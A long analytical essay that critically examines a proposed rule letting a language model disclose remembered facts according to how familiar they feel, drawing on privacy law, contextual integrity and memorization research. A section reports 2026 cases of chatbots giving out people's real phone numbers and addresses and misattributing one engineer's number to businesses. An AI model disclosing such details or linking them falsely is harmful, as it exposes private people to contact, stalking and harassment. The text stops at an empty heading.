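# Using a model's own familiarity with information to decide whether to disclose it

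## The proposal and the argument for it

Large language models learn facts from the very large body of text they are trained on, most of it from the web. These facts include capitals and chemical formulas, but also the names, addresses and personal problems of particular people. Many are common knowledge, but others come from leaks or from pages whose authors expected few readers. A model that answers from memory therefore needs a way to determine which facts it may disclose. One proposal is to use the model's familiarity with a fact as the test. If the model recalls a fact strongly, the fact has probably appeared in many places, so it is probably public and the model may share it.

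Suppose a user in Toronto asks a chatbot without a search tool for the mayor's phone number, and the chatbot's training text contained two numbers. The mayor's office number was on the city's website and hundreds of other pages that copied it. The mayor's personal number appeared once, in a contact list that somebody posted to a forum by mistake. The model may be able to produce either one. A clerk at city hall would remember that the office number is on the letterhead and that the mayor gave out the personal number in confidence, but the model has no such record of how each number was shared.

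Because of how training works, a model can reproduce a fact without its provenance, such as the web address, the date, or the terms on which somebody shared the text. The developer's software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), feeds the model a stretch of them, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. The model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is large when p is small. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. Each document leaves only a small change, spread over weights that every other document has also changed. Training doesn't store provenance separately, so those details never enter the model unless they appear in the training text. If they do appear, for example in a header reading "confidential, do not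 forward", the model learns to predict them like any other words, and it may not reproduce them when it reproduces the fact.

Unlike facts recalled from training, text in a conversation comes with a label for its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a required field that identifies its source as OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. This lets a model treat a sentence from a stranger's web page with more suspicion than the same sentence from the user.

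### The rule and its four premises

A fact's exposure is the number of times it occurred in the training text. Familiarity is any internal sign that the model has encountered a name or fact before, whether or not it can recall the details. Recall confidence, a narrower measure, is how strongly the model favours one answer over others. F(x) is the familiarity of a remembered fact x, on whichever measure the developer prefers, and t is a threshold the developer sets. Under the familiarity rule, the model discloses x if F(x) ≥ t and otherwise withholds it.

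The argument for it has four premises:

1. Facts that occur often in training text are mostly public.
2. The model's memory of a fact grows with repetition.
3. The model can detect how familiar a fact is, and act on it.
4. A public fact is safe to share.

When it answers, the model reasons backwards from a signal of familiarity. A strong signal indicates a strong memory, a strong memory indicates that the training text contained many copies of the fact, many copies indicate that the fact is public, and a public fact is safe to repeat. Each step relies on more assumptions than its short wording suggests.

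Premise 1 is a claim about proportions, and because users do not ask for facts at random, it has to hold for the facts they request. This is a harder standard than holding for the training text as a whole. Suppose a model holds 1,000 highly familiar facts about people, of which 990 are public and 10 are private. The premise is true of 99% of these facts. But if users ask for each private fact fifty times as often as each public one, private facts account for 500 of every 1,490 requests, and the rule discloses private information in about a third of its answers.

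Premise 2 must let the model infer from a strong memory that the information was repeated often in training, since the model has access only to the memory. This requires repetition to be the main cause of strong memories, not just one cause. If a string could be remembered as well for being odd, or for appearing late in training, as for appearing a thousand times, a strong memory would be poor evidence that there were a thousand copies.

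Premise 3 requires both that a usable signal exist and that the model's decision depend on it. The signal must reflect familiarity with the requested information itself. A mayor's name is familiar to the model whatever the status of her personal number, so a rule that responded to the name would release both numbers. The signal must also stay low when the model is making up a plausible number. Developers already ask for something close to this for another purpose. In the first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) ranked possible outcomes from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom, with no answer in between. Its examples include questions about hashes, which are strings computed from data and practically impossible to guess. The model has memorized the hash in one example but not in another. In these examples, how well the model knows a fact determines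 how confidently it should answer. The familiarity rule would use the same signal to decide whether the model may disclose the fact at all, and a signal that is good enough for setting confidence may not be good enough for that decision.

Premise 4 rests on the counterfactual reasoning that disclosing a fact adds little harm if anyone could find it anyway. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to let a model reformat private material that the user has supplied. For example, the model can turn an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, on the grounds that the added risk is minimal when the user already has the content. Premise 4 extends this reasoning from information that one user demonstrably has to information that any user could get. It also requires "public" to mean the same thing as in premise 1, although "printed on many pages" and "free for anyone to use" are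 different properties.

Even if all four premises hold, they support only the half of the rule that says to disclose familiar facts. They give no reason to think that unfamiliar facts are private. Many are not, since most names and facts in the long tail of the training text appear only a few times whether or not anyone minds their being known. The rule withholds them because the model lacks evidence that they are acceptable to disclose, and because wrongly withholding a fact seems less harmful than wrongly disclosing one. Anyone who adopts the rule therefore accepts some wrongful refusals. The rule can also lead to leaks when a private fact has spread widely or somebody has flooded the web with copies of it.

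### An ancestor: k-eidetic memorization

The link between how many sources contain a piece of information and how serious it is to disclose it goes back at least to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details. They needed a way to separate troubling cases from harmless ones, because a model that can spell a common word has in some sense memorized it too.

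Their definition has two steps. A string s is extractable if there is some prompt after which s is the continuation that the model rates most probable. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and also occurs in at most k of the documents x that make up the training set X:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Memorization is more worrying when k is smaller. A city's postal code that appears on thousands of pages satisfies the definition only for a large k, and nobody is harmed when a model recites it. A private person's phone number that appears on a single page satisfies it for k = 1. Because k counts documents rather than occurrences, Carlini and colleagues treated one 87-character string they extracted as a case of k = 1, even though it occurred ten times in the training text, all in the same document.

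The familiarity rule adopts this ordering without having the count, k. The researchers could establish k because OpenAI searched the training set for them. A model in the middle of a conversation cannot run such a search, so the rule substitutes the strength of the model's memory for k. But the definition is meant to identify strings that a model remembers well even though few documents contained them. The paper that best expresses the intuition behind the rule therefore also contains the first counterexamples to it, the strings that are extractable at k = 1. A model can recite such a string although only one document contained it, and the string could well pass the threshold on a measure such as recall confidence.

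### What the rule offers, and what developers ask for

The rule is still attractive because it needs no retrieval, so it would work for a model running on a laptop with no internet connection. It also avoids two crude policies, refusing every question about a person and answering every one. Both are errors under OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the Spec, a model should give a Toronto user the mayor's office number but refuse to give her personal cell number. If the model's exposure to the two numbers differs as much as one would expect, a familiarity threshold would separate them correctly without a specific rule for mayors' phone numbers.

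Another advantage of familiarity is that, in principle, it does not depend on what the user says. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent. A user can claim to be the mayor's sister, and the model cannot check. Training fixes the model's familiarity with information before the conversation starts, so the claim should not change it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and act, credits clear rules with this kind of benefit, because they are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate into bad behaviour. Anthropic still prefers to cultivate judgment in most matters, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where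 errors would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation. Leaking a home address could plausibly meet the first condition, but giving out a mayor's office number clearly would not.

Defenders of the familiarity rule can also cite developers' guidance on information that is already available, but it supports them only in part. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 includes the counterfactual impact of an answer among the factors for weighing a possible harm, and gives freely available information as the example. It also includes individual privacy among the values to weigh. Availability therefore lowers the estimated harm, but other considerations can still outweigh it. A rule that releases everything above a threshold t ignores those considerations.

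In its 2024 draft, OpenAI included a rule on information hazards that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, not personal facts. Under that rule, the model was to default to providing information that is "generally easy to find online", wording that seems to endorse the proposal outright. For private or sensitive information, however, OpenAI told the model in the same draft to refuse requests "even if the information is available somewhere online". By October 2025 the company had also dropped the easy-to-find clause from the hazards rule and instead barred detailed, actionable instructions, giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine as an example that no context could excuse.

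The privacy rule of October 2025 keeps the 2024 wording and adds that the model should provide information about public figures if it is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". Premise 4 would make the condition about harm redundant, since anything public would already count as safe, but OpenAI evidently disagreed. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the contact details of everyone at a company called Acme, including Social Security and credit card numbers. The approved answer leaves those numbers out, "even if they've leaked online". OpenAI also wants the model to support personal data with citations when possible. A model can do that with a search tool, but when it answers from memory it has no source to cite, however high its familiarity score.

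OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganized around five values, including harm minimization. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a new section covers using context and memory while respecting privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He did notice that OpenAI's description of its root-level rules, which no user or developer can override, now puts more stress on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

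One of the new examples shows how much easier such decisions are when the model can see where information came from. A user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant. The model has access to a confirmation email for an earlier order, in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy to the user and ask whether to add a note. If the model tells the new restaurant without asking, OpenAI marks the answer as a failure to respect contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. The model can get this right because it can see the email's sender and purpose. If it had learned of the allergy from training text, it would have had only the fact and perhaps some sense of having seen it often.

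All of this guidance describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully match, and none of it amounts to the familiarity rule. No published study seems to have tested the whole rule either. A test would need facts whose appearances in a known training set have been counted, human judgments about which of those facts a model may properly repeat, and a model that decides whether to answer or refuse based on its familiarity signal. Researchers have worked on each of these parts, mostly to answer other questions.

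## What "public" means, and whether a public fact is safe to repeat

Premises 1 and 4 of the argument for the familiarity rule both depend on the word "public": facts that occur often are mostly public, and public facts are safe to share. The word has at least six meanings that matter for disclosure:

- Accessible: anybody willing to look could obtain the fact, however long it took.
- Easy to find: an ordinary person could obtain it in a few minutes, for instance with one web search.
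- Widely known: many people actually know it.
- Common knowledge: everybody in a group knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.
- Lawfully released: whoever put the fact into circulation had the legal right to do so.
- Officially confirmed: the person or institution in a position to know has acknowledged it.

A fact can be public in one of these senses and not in another. A divorce file that exists only on paper may be accessible to any visitor to the county courthouse, but somebody in another state would not find it easily. The opening hours of a village library are easy to find, but almost nobody knows them. If every employee has privately heard that an office will close, but nobody knows whether the others have heard, the closure is widely known but not common knowledge. They may keep quiet until a manager announces it, even though they learn nothing new about the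 office from the announcement.

Calling a fact "widely known" also requires saying who knows it. In 1975 Oliver Sipple interfered with an attempt to assassinate President Ford, and newspapers covering the story revealed that he was gay. He sued, but a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit, largely because hundreds of people in several cities already knew. Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, treats the ruling as an example of courts equating "public" with "broadly known". That test overlooks Sipple's parents, brothers and sisters, who did not know and whose knowledge mattered most to him.

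The number of people who can find a fact, or who know it, doesn't show whether its release was lawful. Thousands of web pages may carry an actor's stolen medical records, while a land registry lawfully publishes mortgage deeds that hardly anybody reads. Official releases can also be mistakes. The US Social Security Administration's Death Master File should list only dead people, but a 2008 audit found that it had disclosed the Social Security numbers of as many as 20,000 living Americans, according to IAPP's *Assessing public information in the digital age* (2012).

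The government may refuse to confirm a fact even when it appears in open records. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Department of Justice told journalists that it had no record of financial crimes by Charles Medico, a businessman, but refused to say whether it had a record of any other crimes. Courts usually document arrests and convictions in files that anyone can inspect, so a conviction of Medico's could have been accessible for years while the government declined to acknowledge it.

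### What repetition indicates, and what a disclosure decision needs

High exposure shows at best that a fact is widely written about, which is similar to being widely known but not the same. Software can copy one directory entry to a thousand sites that nobody reads, and everybody on a street may know which neighbour drinks without anybody writing it down. Repetition is a less reliable sign that a fact is easy to find, because pages may have disappeared since the developer collected them. It is a poor sign that a fact was released lawfully, since people copy a sensational leak at least as eagerly as a press release.

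A decision to disclose depends on other senses. The counterfactual argument for premise 4 is about how easily people could get the fact today without the model. Suppose that N₀ people a year would then try to learn it and a fraction q₀ of them would succeed. With the model, N₁ people try and a fraction q₁ succeed. If each person who learns the fact causes harm h on average, the model adds harm of

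h(N₁q₁ − N₀q₀)

For a senator's date of birth, q₀ is close to 1 and a chatbot is unlikely to lead many more people to ask, so the added harm is close to zero. For an old conviction in a paper file, perhaps 100 people a year are curious and 2 of them go to the courthouse. If the model answers all 100, it adds 98h. If the ease of asking leads another 400 people to ask, the total added harm is 498h. Anyone can access both facts, but the argument that repetition does no harm fits only the senator's date of birth.

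Whether information was released lawfully also matters, apart from how much harm repeating it would add. A stolen medical record may be so easy to find online that repeating it adds little measurable harm, but a developer could still have good reason not to distribute it further. OpenAI's instruction to leave out Social Security numbers even when they have leaked online fits this view.

The familiarity rule therefore detects whether a fact has been widely written about, while the decision depends on something like whether the fact is easy to find now and was released on terms that allow this use. Capital cities and the phone numbers of mayors' offices meet both tests, which is probably why the rule seems so natural. People would only want a rule for facts that meet one test but not the other.

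### No settled meaning in the law

Lawyers have needed a working definition of "public information" for more than a century. Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, surveyed American law for one and concluded that "nobody knows what 'public' means". Judges, regulators and researchers use the word in three ways, usually without saying which they mean.

People most often use "public" as a description, meaning that information is freely accessible, widely known, or of interest to society. "Freely accessible" is the most common meaning and, in Hartzog's view, the one that creates the most problems for privacy, because it depends on guesses about what somebody could have seen. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to look into a man's yard from a plane, because anyone flying over could have looked down. Courts have reasoned about the web in the same way, and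 tend to treat a page as public if it needs no password, whether it is ESPN.com or an obscure family blog.

The second use of "public" simply means "not private." This is harmless as shorthand, but it can't justify anything. If a judge using this definition rules that a fact is not private because it is public, the reasoning is circular.

In the third use, "public" means that a legislature or agency has designated certain records as open, usually after weighing the value of openness against possible exemptions. Hartzog finds this the most concrete of the three uses because someone has made the value judgment, but authorities have designated only a tiny share of the world's information this way.

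The vagueness has practical consequences. In 2016 Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences, without removing identifying details. One researcher responded to criticism by saying the data was already public. Other people could access the profiles, but the researcher treated this as if it settled whether a stranger could collect and republish them all. Hartzog concludes that calling information public is a judgment about how people may use it, and that somebody should defend that judgment openly.

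The survey partly supports the familiarity rule, because among the descriptive senses of "public", Hartzog considers "widely known" more defensible than "freely accessible". It requires less speculation and is more likely to match what people expected when they disclosed something. A rule based on repetition is closer to "widely known", so it would block disclosure of the contents of an obscure family blog that a court might well call public. But if "public" is partly a value judgment, no threshold t can be correct as a matter of fact, and the developer makes that judgment by choosing t.

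### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory, privacy depends on whether a particular transfer of a fact is appropriate, not on whether the fact is public. She developed the idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with monitoring people in public places, which older theories of privacy handled badly. Each social setting has norms about what information people may gather there and how they may pass it on. A practice that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if everything it collects was in plain view.

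The norms have five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves). Changing one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. *Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor and then sells the same records to a marketing company. The sharing would not bother many people, but the sale would. The two flows differ only in the recipient and the terms.

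Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Privacy of Public Data*, apply this to the division between public and private information. They argue that the type of information is only one of several variables that shape people's expectations, so a law or policy that divides facts into protected and unprotected categories will go wrong. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) provide some empirical support, finding that people's ratings of how "sensitive" information is were not stable and depended strongly on context and use.

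A familiarity score contains almost none of what this theory requires. It may correlate loosely with the type of information, but it doesn't indicate who first shared the fact, with whom, or on what terms. The model has some information about the user, who would receive the fact, but the familiarity rule ignores that too. Under the rule, a woman's former husband and her new employer would get the same answer about where she lives.

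Contextual integrity can fairly be criticized as harder to apply than a threshold. Norms for what a chatbot may tell a stranger have had only a few years to form, and people disagree about them. A model that has lost a fact's provenance also can't be certain of the original setting, though it can often guess. A home address in a lawsuit, a phone number on a sign-up sheet and a diagnosis in a support group each come from settings with recognizable norms. The model has to base such a guess on the fact's content, because the number of copies doesn't reveal the setting.

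### Practical obscurity and the harm of compilation

The Medico case is the standard source for the idea that people are protected when information about them takes effort to find. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for any arrests and convictions of Charles Medico and three relatives. A Pennsylvania state commission had described their firm, Medico Industries, as a lawful business controlled by organized crime, and the firm had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the three relatives' records after the men had died, but refused to release Charles Medico's. By then it held such files, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people.

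The journalists argued that the events in a rap sheet had already been disclosed to the public, so Medico had almost no privacy left to protect. An appeals court largely agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, calling the argument a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The justices reasoned that nobody would have needed to sue for the summaries if they had been freely available. They also noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries even though the individual events were public record. The Court described what Medico stood to lose with the government's phrase "practical obscurity".

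The justices also considered the passage of time. They recalled an earlier case in which the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary proceedings on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually with the names removed. The Court had recognized that a former cadet still had a privacy interest in not being identified years later, because fellow cadets might never have worked out who was involved or might have "wholly forgotten" it. A fact can thus become less public as people forget it, but the number of times it appears in a training set does not fall and may grow as archives go online.

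The ruling interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must hand over, and gives nobody a general right to obscurity. The Court also approved a categorical rule that lets agencies withhold private citizens' rap sheets without weighing each case. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but was reluctant to go that far. Vile (2009) recounts in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that Blackmun mentioned a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud, whose record the public might properly see. The familiarity rule is also categorical, and it would treat the candidate's conviction and a private citizen's the same if the model found them equally familiar.

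The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a related result about search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia had printed two notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The newspaper had published the notices lawfully, on a ministry's orders, and the Spanish data protection authority did not require it to remove them. But the Court held that people can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, or has become so with time. A person's role in public life can outweigh that right.

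Delisting leaves the page online and does not change the number of copies. Anyone who has the address, or who searches for the auction using different search terms, can still read it, so the fact stays accessible but becomes harder to find. A model trained on the newspaper's archive would be as familiar with the notice after the ruling as before it, and nothing in the model would reflect that Costeja had won unless somebody told its developer.

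Both courts worried about compilation. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that compilations can affect privacy beyond "the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The European judges objected that a search on a name gives any user a structured overview of a person's life. AI agents have made such overviews very cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a small amount of identifying information, typically a name and an affiliation, and searches public sources for more. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, within 10 minutes and for less than $3 each.

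In one of their examples, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a computer security conference, with the name masked, and mentions that it is a first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. Comparing these details with the conference's published list of accepted papers, authors and affiliations gives the student's name. Neither post identifies the student on its own, and the conference had an ordinary reason to publish its list.

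Under the familiarity rule, a model judges each fact separately. This may be enough to protect an obscure student, since each fact would probably fall below the threshold if the model had to recall it. But for a schoolteacher who also sits on the town council, the employer, neighbourhood, church and usual running route might each be familiar enough to disclose. A stalker could then get all four by asking four questions, because the rule doesn't require the model to consider the facts in combination.

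Compiling public information can also change what people are willing to do. *How public should public records be* (University of Washington, 2012) describes research on putting campaign contributions and property transactions online. The research suggested that easy access may make some people less willing to take part in public activities, even though donors' names were already open to inspection before the records went online.

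### The case for repeating public facts

The opposing view has good arguments and a long history in American law. Under the standard summary of tort law, nobody is liable for giving further publicity to information that is already public. In 1975 the US Supreme Court protected a broadcaster that had named a rape victim, because the name came from public court records. The justices thought that punishing the broadcaster would lead the press to "timidity and self-censorship". Later decisions extended similar protection to other truthful information that journalists had lawfully obtained about matters of public significance.

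Hartzog cites several scholars who reject the idea of practical obscurity itself. Heidi Reamer Anderson argues that a perceived, potential harm to privacy does not justify legal limits on collecting and reporting truthful information that people shared in public. Jane Kirtley argues that gathering records in one place does not reduce the public's interest in them if they were already public at their source. These arguments have force, because a record that only people with time, money or a lawyer can find is of little use for holding anybody to account. Obscurity also protects a fraudulent contractor as well as a private citizen. The Medico case began with journalists looking into defence contracts, and after the ruling they still did not have Charles Medico's file.

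The argument that repeating a public fact adds little harm is also correct for many facts. When anyone can find something in seconds, refusing to repeat it inconveniences honest users and barely slows malicious ones. A model that withheld a minister's voting record or a company's registered address would somewhat harm public debate without protecting anyone.

However, these arguments do not fully support premise 4. The press cases limit when a court may punish a speaker, and a developer that decides not to repeat a private person's phone number violates nobody's freedom of speech. The cases also depend on the information being lawfully obtained and publicly significant, and a model's familiarity measures neither. The argument about added harm requires a high q₀, but q₀ is not high for a fact in a paper archive or on the ninth page of search results. Jonathan Mintz, a legal scholar whom Hartzog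 also quotes, takes the sensible middle position that a fact's earlier appearance in public weakens the privacy interest in it but does not abolish it.

Premise 4 therefore holds for facts that are easy to find today, that somebody released for general use, and that do not help the user track a particular person. Most of what people ask a chatbot meets these conditions, but much of what is technically public does not.

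### Publicly available data under California law and the GDPR

Two influential privacy laws disagree on whether public availability removes protection. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. This exclusion covers information lawfully available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information passed on by someone the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. The Act separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information of public concern. Biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge stays protected, whatever its source.

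Most of these tests concern how a fact was released. The Act would not normally cover a home address in a property register, even if only one record contained it. A phone number that its owner gave only to the members of a workshop would still be covered, however many sites later copied it without permission. The "widely distributed media" test is closest to the familiarity rule, but it also requires a reasonable belief that the release was lawful, and a feeling of having seen a fact many times seems a weak basis for that belief.

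The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers publicly available personal data, contrary to a claim that has appeared in the press. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) write in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that such data "does not lose its legal status simply because it has been made public". Article 14 requires organisations that obtain personal data from somewhere other than the person to disclose the source and whether it was publicly accessible. The second requirement would be pointless if the GDPR did not cover public data.

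Whether information is public does sometimes matter under the GDPR. Article 9 prohibits processing especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, but one of the exceptions covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". A leak by somebody else does not meet this condition, and an organisation that relies on the exception still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The regulation also makes allowances for journalism and freedom of expression, which can be grounds for refusing a request for erasure.

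It is less certain how either law applies to facts stored in a model's weights. Nolte and colleagues argue that a model from which someone can extract personal data is itself personal data, which would give people rights of access and erasure against the model. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark take the opposite view, arguing that training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, does not automatically treat models trained on personal data as anonymous. Since 2025, the California Act has explicitly listed AI systems that can output personal information as a format in which personal information can exist.

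A developer that serves both markets faces two different defaults, and neither depends on how many copies of the information exist. A model using the familiarity rule might release a widely copied address that the GDPR protects and withhold a rarely copied one that California law does not protect.

### Chatbots and real phone numbers in 2026

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real contact details. The article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemini gave out a phone number that its owner had shared for a workshop. Another case involved a number that had appeared online once, in 2015, and a third involved a professor's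 address pieced together from property records.

The details in all three cases were accessible but public in few other senses. In the terms of contextual integrity, when Gemini repeated the workshop number, the subject and the type of information stayed the same, but the recipient changed from a workshop participant to anybody, and the transmission principle changed from "so that we can organize this event" to "on request". The 2015 number had barely been repeated. Property records are the strongest case for disclosure because the government designated them as open, but it did so mainly so that people could establish who owns what. Using them to find where a particular professor lives is a different purpose, and it required piecing information together.

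If the chatbots had recalled these details from training, the familiarity rule might have worked well. A number that occurred once and a workshop number on a single page would probably both fall below any sensible threshold. The address might not, because data brokers copy property records. But the reports don't establish whether a chatbot remembered a detail or looked it up while answering. If it looked the detail up, the rule would not have applied, because the answer would have depended little on the model's memory.

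The same doubt applies to *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), in which a Gizmodo journalist asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that he had used for many years but no longer has, along with an old address. Both seemed to come from a PDF of a records request he had sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched for them. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him a different Matt Novak's. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his phone number. However, Perplexity gave his user name on the messaging app Signal, and Gemini correctly named him as the owner when he typed in a number that he gives out freely.

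Chatbots can also cause harm by attaching a real phone number to the wrong name. Novak notes that Guo's article includes a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) describes a similar, later case in Spain, where an engineer was contacted this way at least eight times in three months after Gemini and ChatGPT presented his number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. Even if the number and the pharmacies were both public, the statement linking them was false and harmed the engineer.

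Novak also compares the present alarm with the phone book, which every American city used to deliver to its residents and which listed nearly everyone's number and address. Those entries were fully public by most of the definitions in this section, because they were accessible, easy to find and lawfully released. They were also local and hard to search by number, and each new edition replaced the old one. People now treat a phone number as almost secret, even while they post holiday photographs that would have seemed intimate in the 1990s. If a model had learned a number from many scanned directories, the number would get a high familiarity score, but the score would reflect how freely people printed phone numbers in 1995.

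## How repetition in training text becomes memory

Treating a high familiarity score as a sign that a fact appears in many printed directories relies on premise 2, that a model's memory of a fact grows with repetition. Researchers have confirmed that it does on average, by inserting texts into training data a chosen number of times. But the familiarity rule requires the reverse, that a strong memory indicates many copies, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

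Repeated text can become memorized because training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss on each copy. Suppose a model in training reaches a digit of the mayor's office number and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.10, no better than a blind guess. Its loss on that digit is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability to, say, 0.13, which lowers the loss to about 2.0. Training on many other documents then changes the same weights, and the probability may fall to 0.11 before a second copy of the number raises it again. If copies appear often enough, these increases exceed the decreases between them, and the model eventually becomes able to produce the whole number.

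Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured both the gains and the slippage in Pythia, a family of open models whose training text researchers can search. They split each change in the loss on a text x into contributions from the components ρ of a training update, such as the individual texts in the batch:

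contribution of ρ = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u_ρ‖ · cos(Φ(x), u_ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the update. It points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and its length measures how sensitive the loss is to the weights. Component ρ subtracts the vector u_ρ from the weights. If the two vectors point roughly the same way, their cosine is positive and the component makes the model better at x. A negative cosine means the component makes the model worse at x, which amounts to forgetting.

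Eichin and colleagues counted a text as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the cosine between a text and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts that occurred more than five times in training. It was around 0.25 for those that occurred five times or fewer, and around 0.18 for texts the model had not memorized. Updates from other data weakened the model's memory of the much-repeated texts the most, starting early in training and increasing over time, but further copies restored it. Other updates hardly worked against the rare memorized texts, which would explain how a model can keep them after so few exposures. The study covered only 32 texts of each kind and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, so this account of the mechanism is plausible but not settled.

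### Stored text, stored facts and predictable text

A correct completion does not show what the model has stored. It may have stored the exact words, which researchers call verbatim memorization. It may have stored the fact, so that it can answer a question worded unlike anything in its training text. Or it may have stored neither and completed the text correctly because the text was easy to predict. For example, a model trained on many rental contracts can finish a standard clause in a contract that was not in its training text.

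An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows how much predictability can matter. The researchers took 1,000 texts that the open model OLMo-2-1B had memorized, removed every verbatim copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word. Licences were especially common among the memorized documents, and near-copies may have survived the removal. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) deals with near-copies by counting a text as part of the training data if it shares even one run of n consecutive tokens with any training document. A smaller n catches looser resemblances.

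Confident recall is better evidence of memory for phone numbers, whose digits are hard to guess, than for personal facts that correlate with a name. A model may confidently state a stranger's nationality when it has only inferred it from the surname, and a familiarity score based on recall confidence would count that guess as a memory.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a definition that excludes predictable text. It compares models trained with a particular document x to models trained without it:

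mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on a software licence predict 95% of it correctly and models not trained on it predict 93%, the licence scores 0.02. If models trained on a document containing a phone number predict 90% of the number's digits correctly and models not trained on the document predict 10%, the number scores 0.80.

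Training a separate pair of models for every document would take far too much compute, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. They scored each document by comparing the models that had seen it with those that had not. Tables, multilingual pages and text in capital letters scored highest, usually followed by reports of specific news events. Articles generated from a template, such as a series on stock options in which little changed except the company and the prices, scored close to zero. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

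This is the reverse of the usual relation between copies and memorization, because the definition is about whether the model's memory depends on one particular document. If a text has n copies and each enters a model's training subset with probability 1/4, a model missing one copy has a 1 − 0.75ⁿ⁻¹ chance of having seen at least one of the others. That chance is 25% for two copies and about 92% for ten.

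The definition is therefore closer than strength of memory to what the familiarity rule is meant to detect. If a model recalls a fact well only because of one document, few people wrote that fact down. But a low score is weak evidence that a fact is public, since ten copies of a leaked list could be enough to produce a low score. A deployed model also can't calculate its own score, because that would require hundreds of other models. The models in the study were small and went over their data 60 times, so a single document influenced them far more than it would influence most large models.

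### The Hubble experiment

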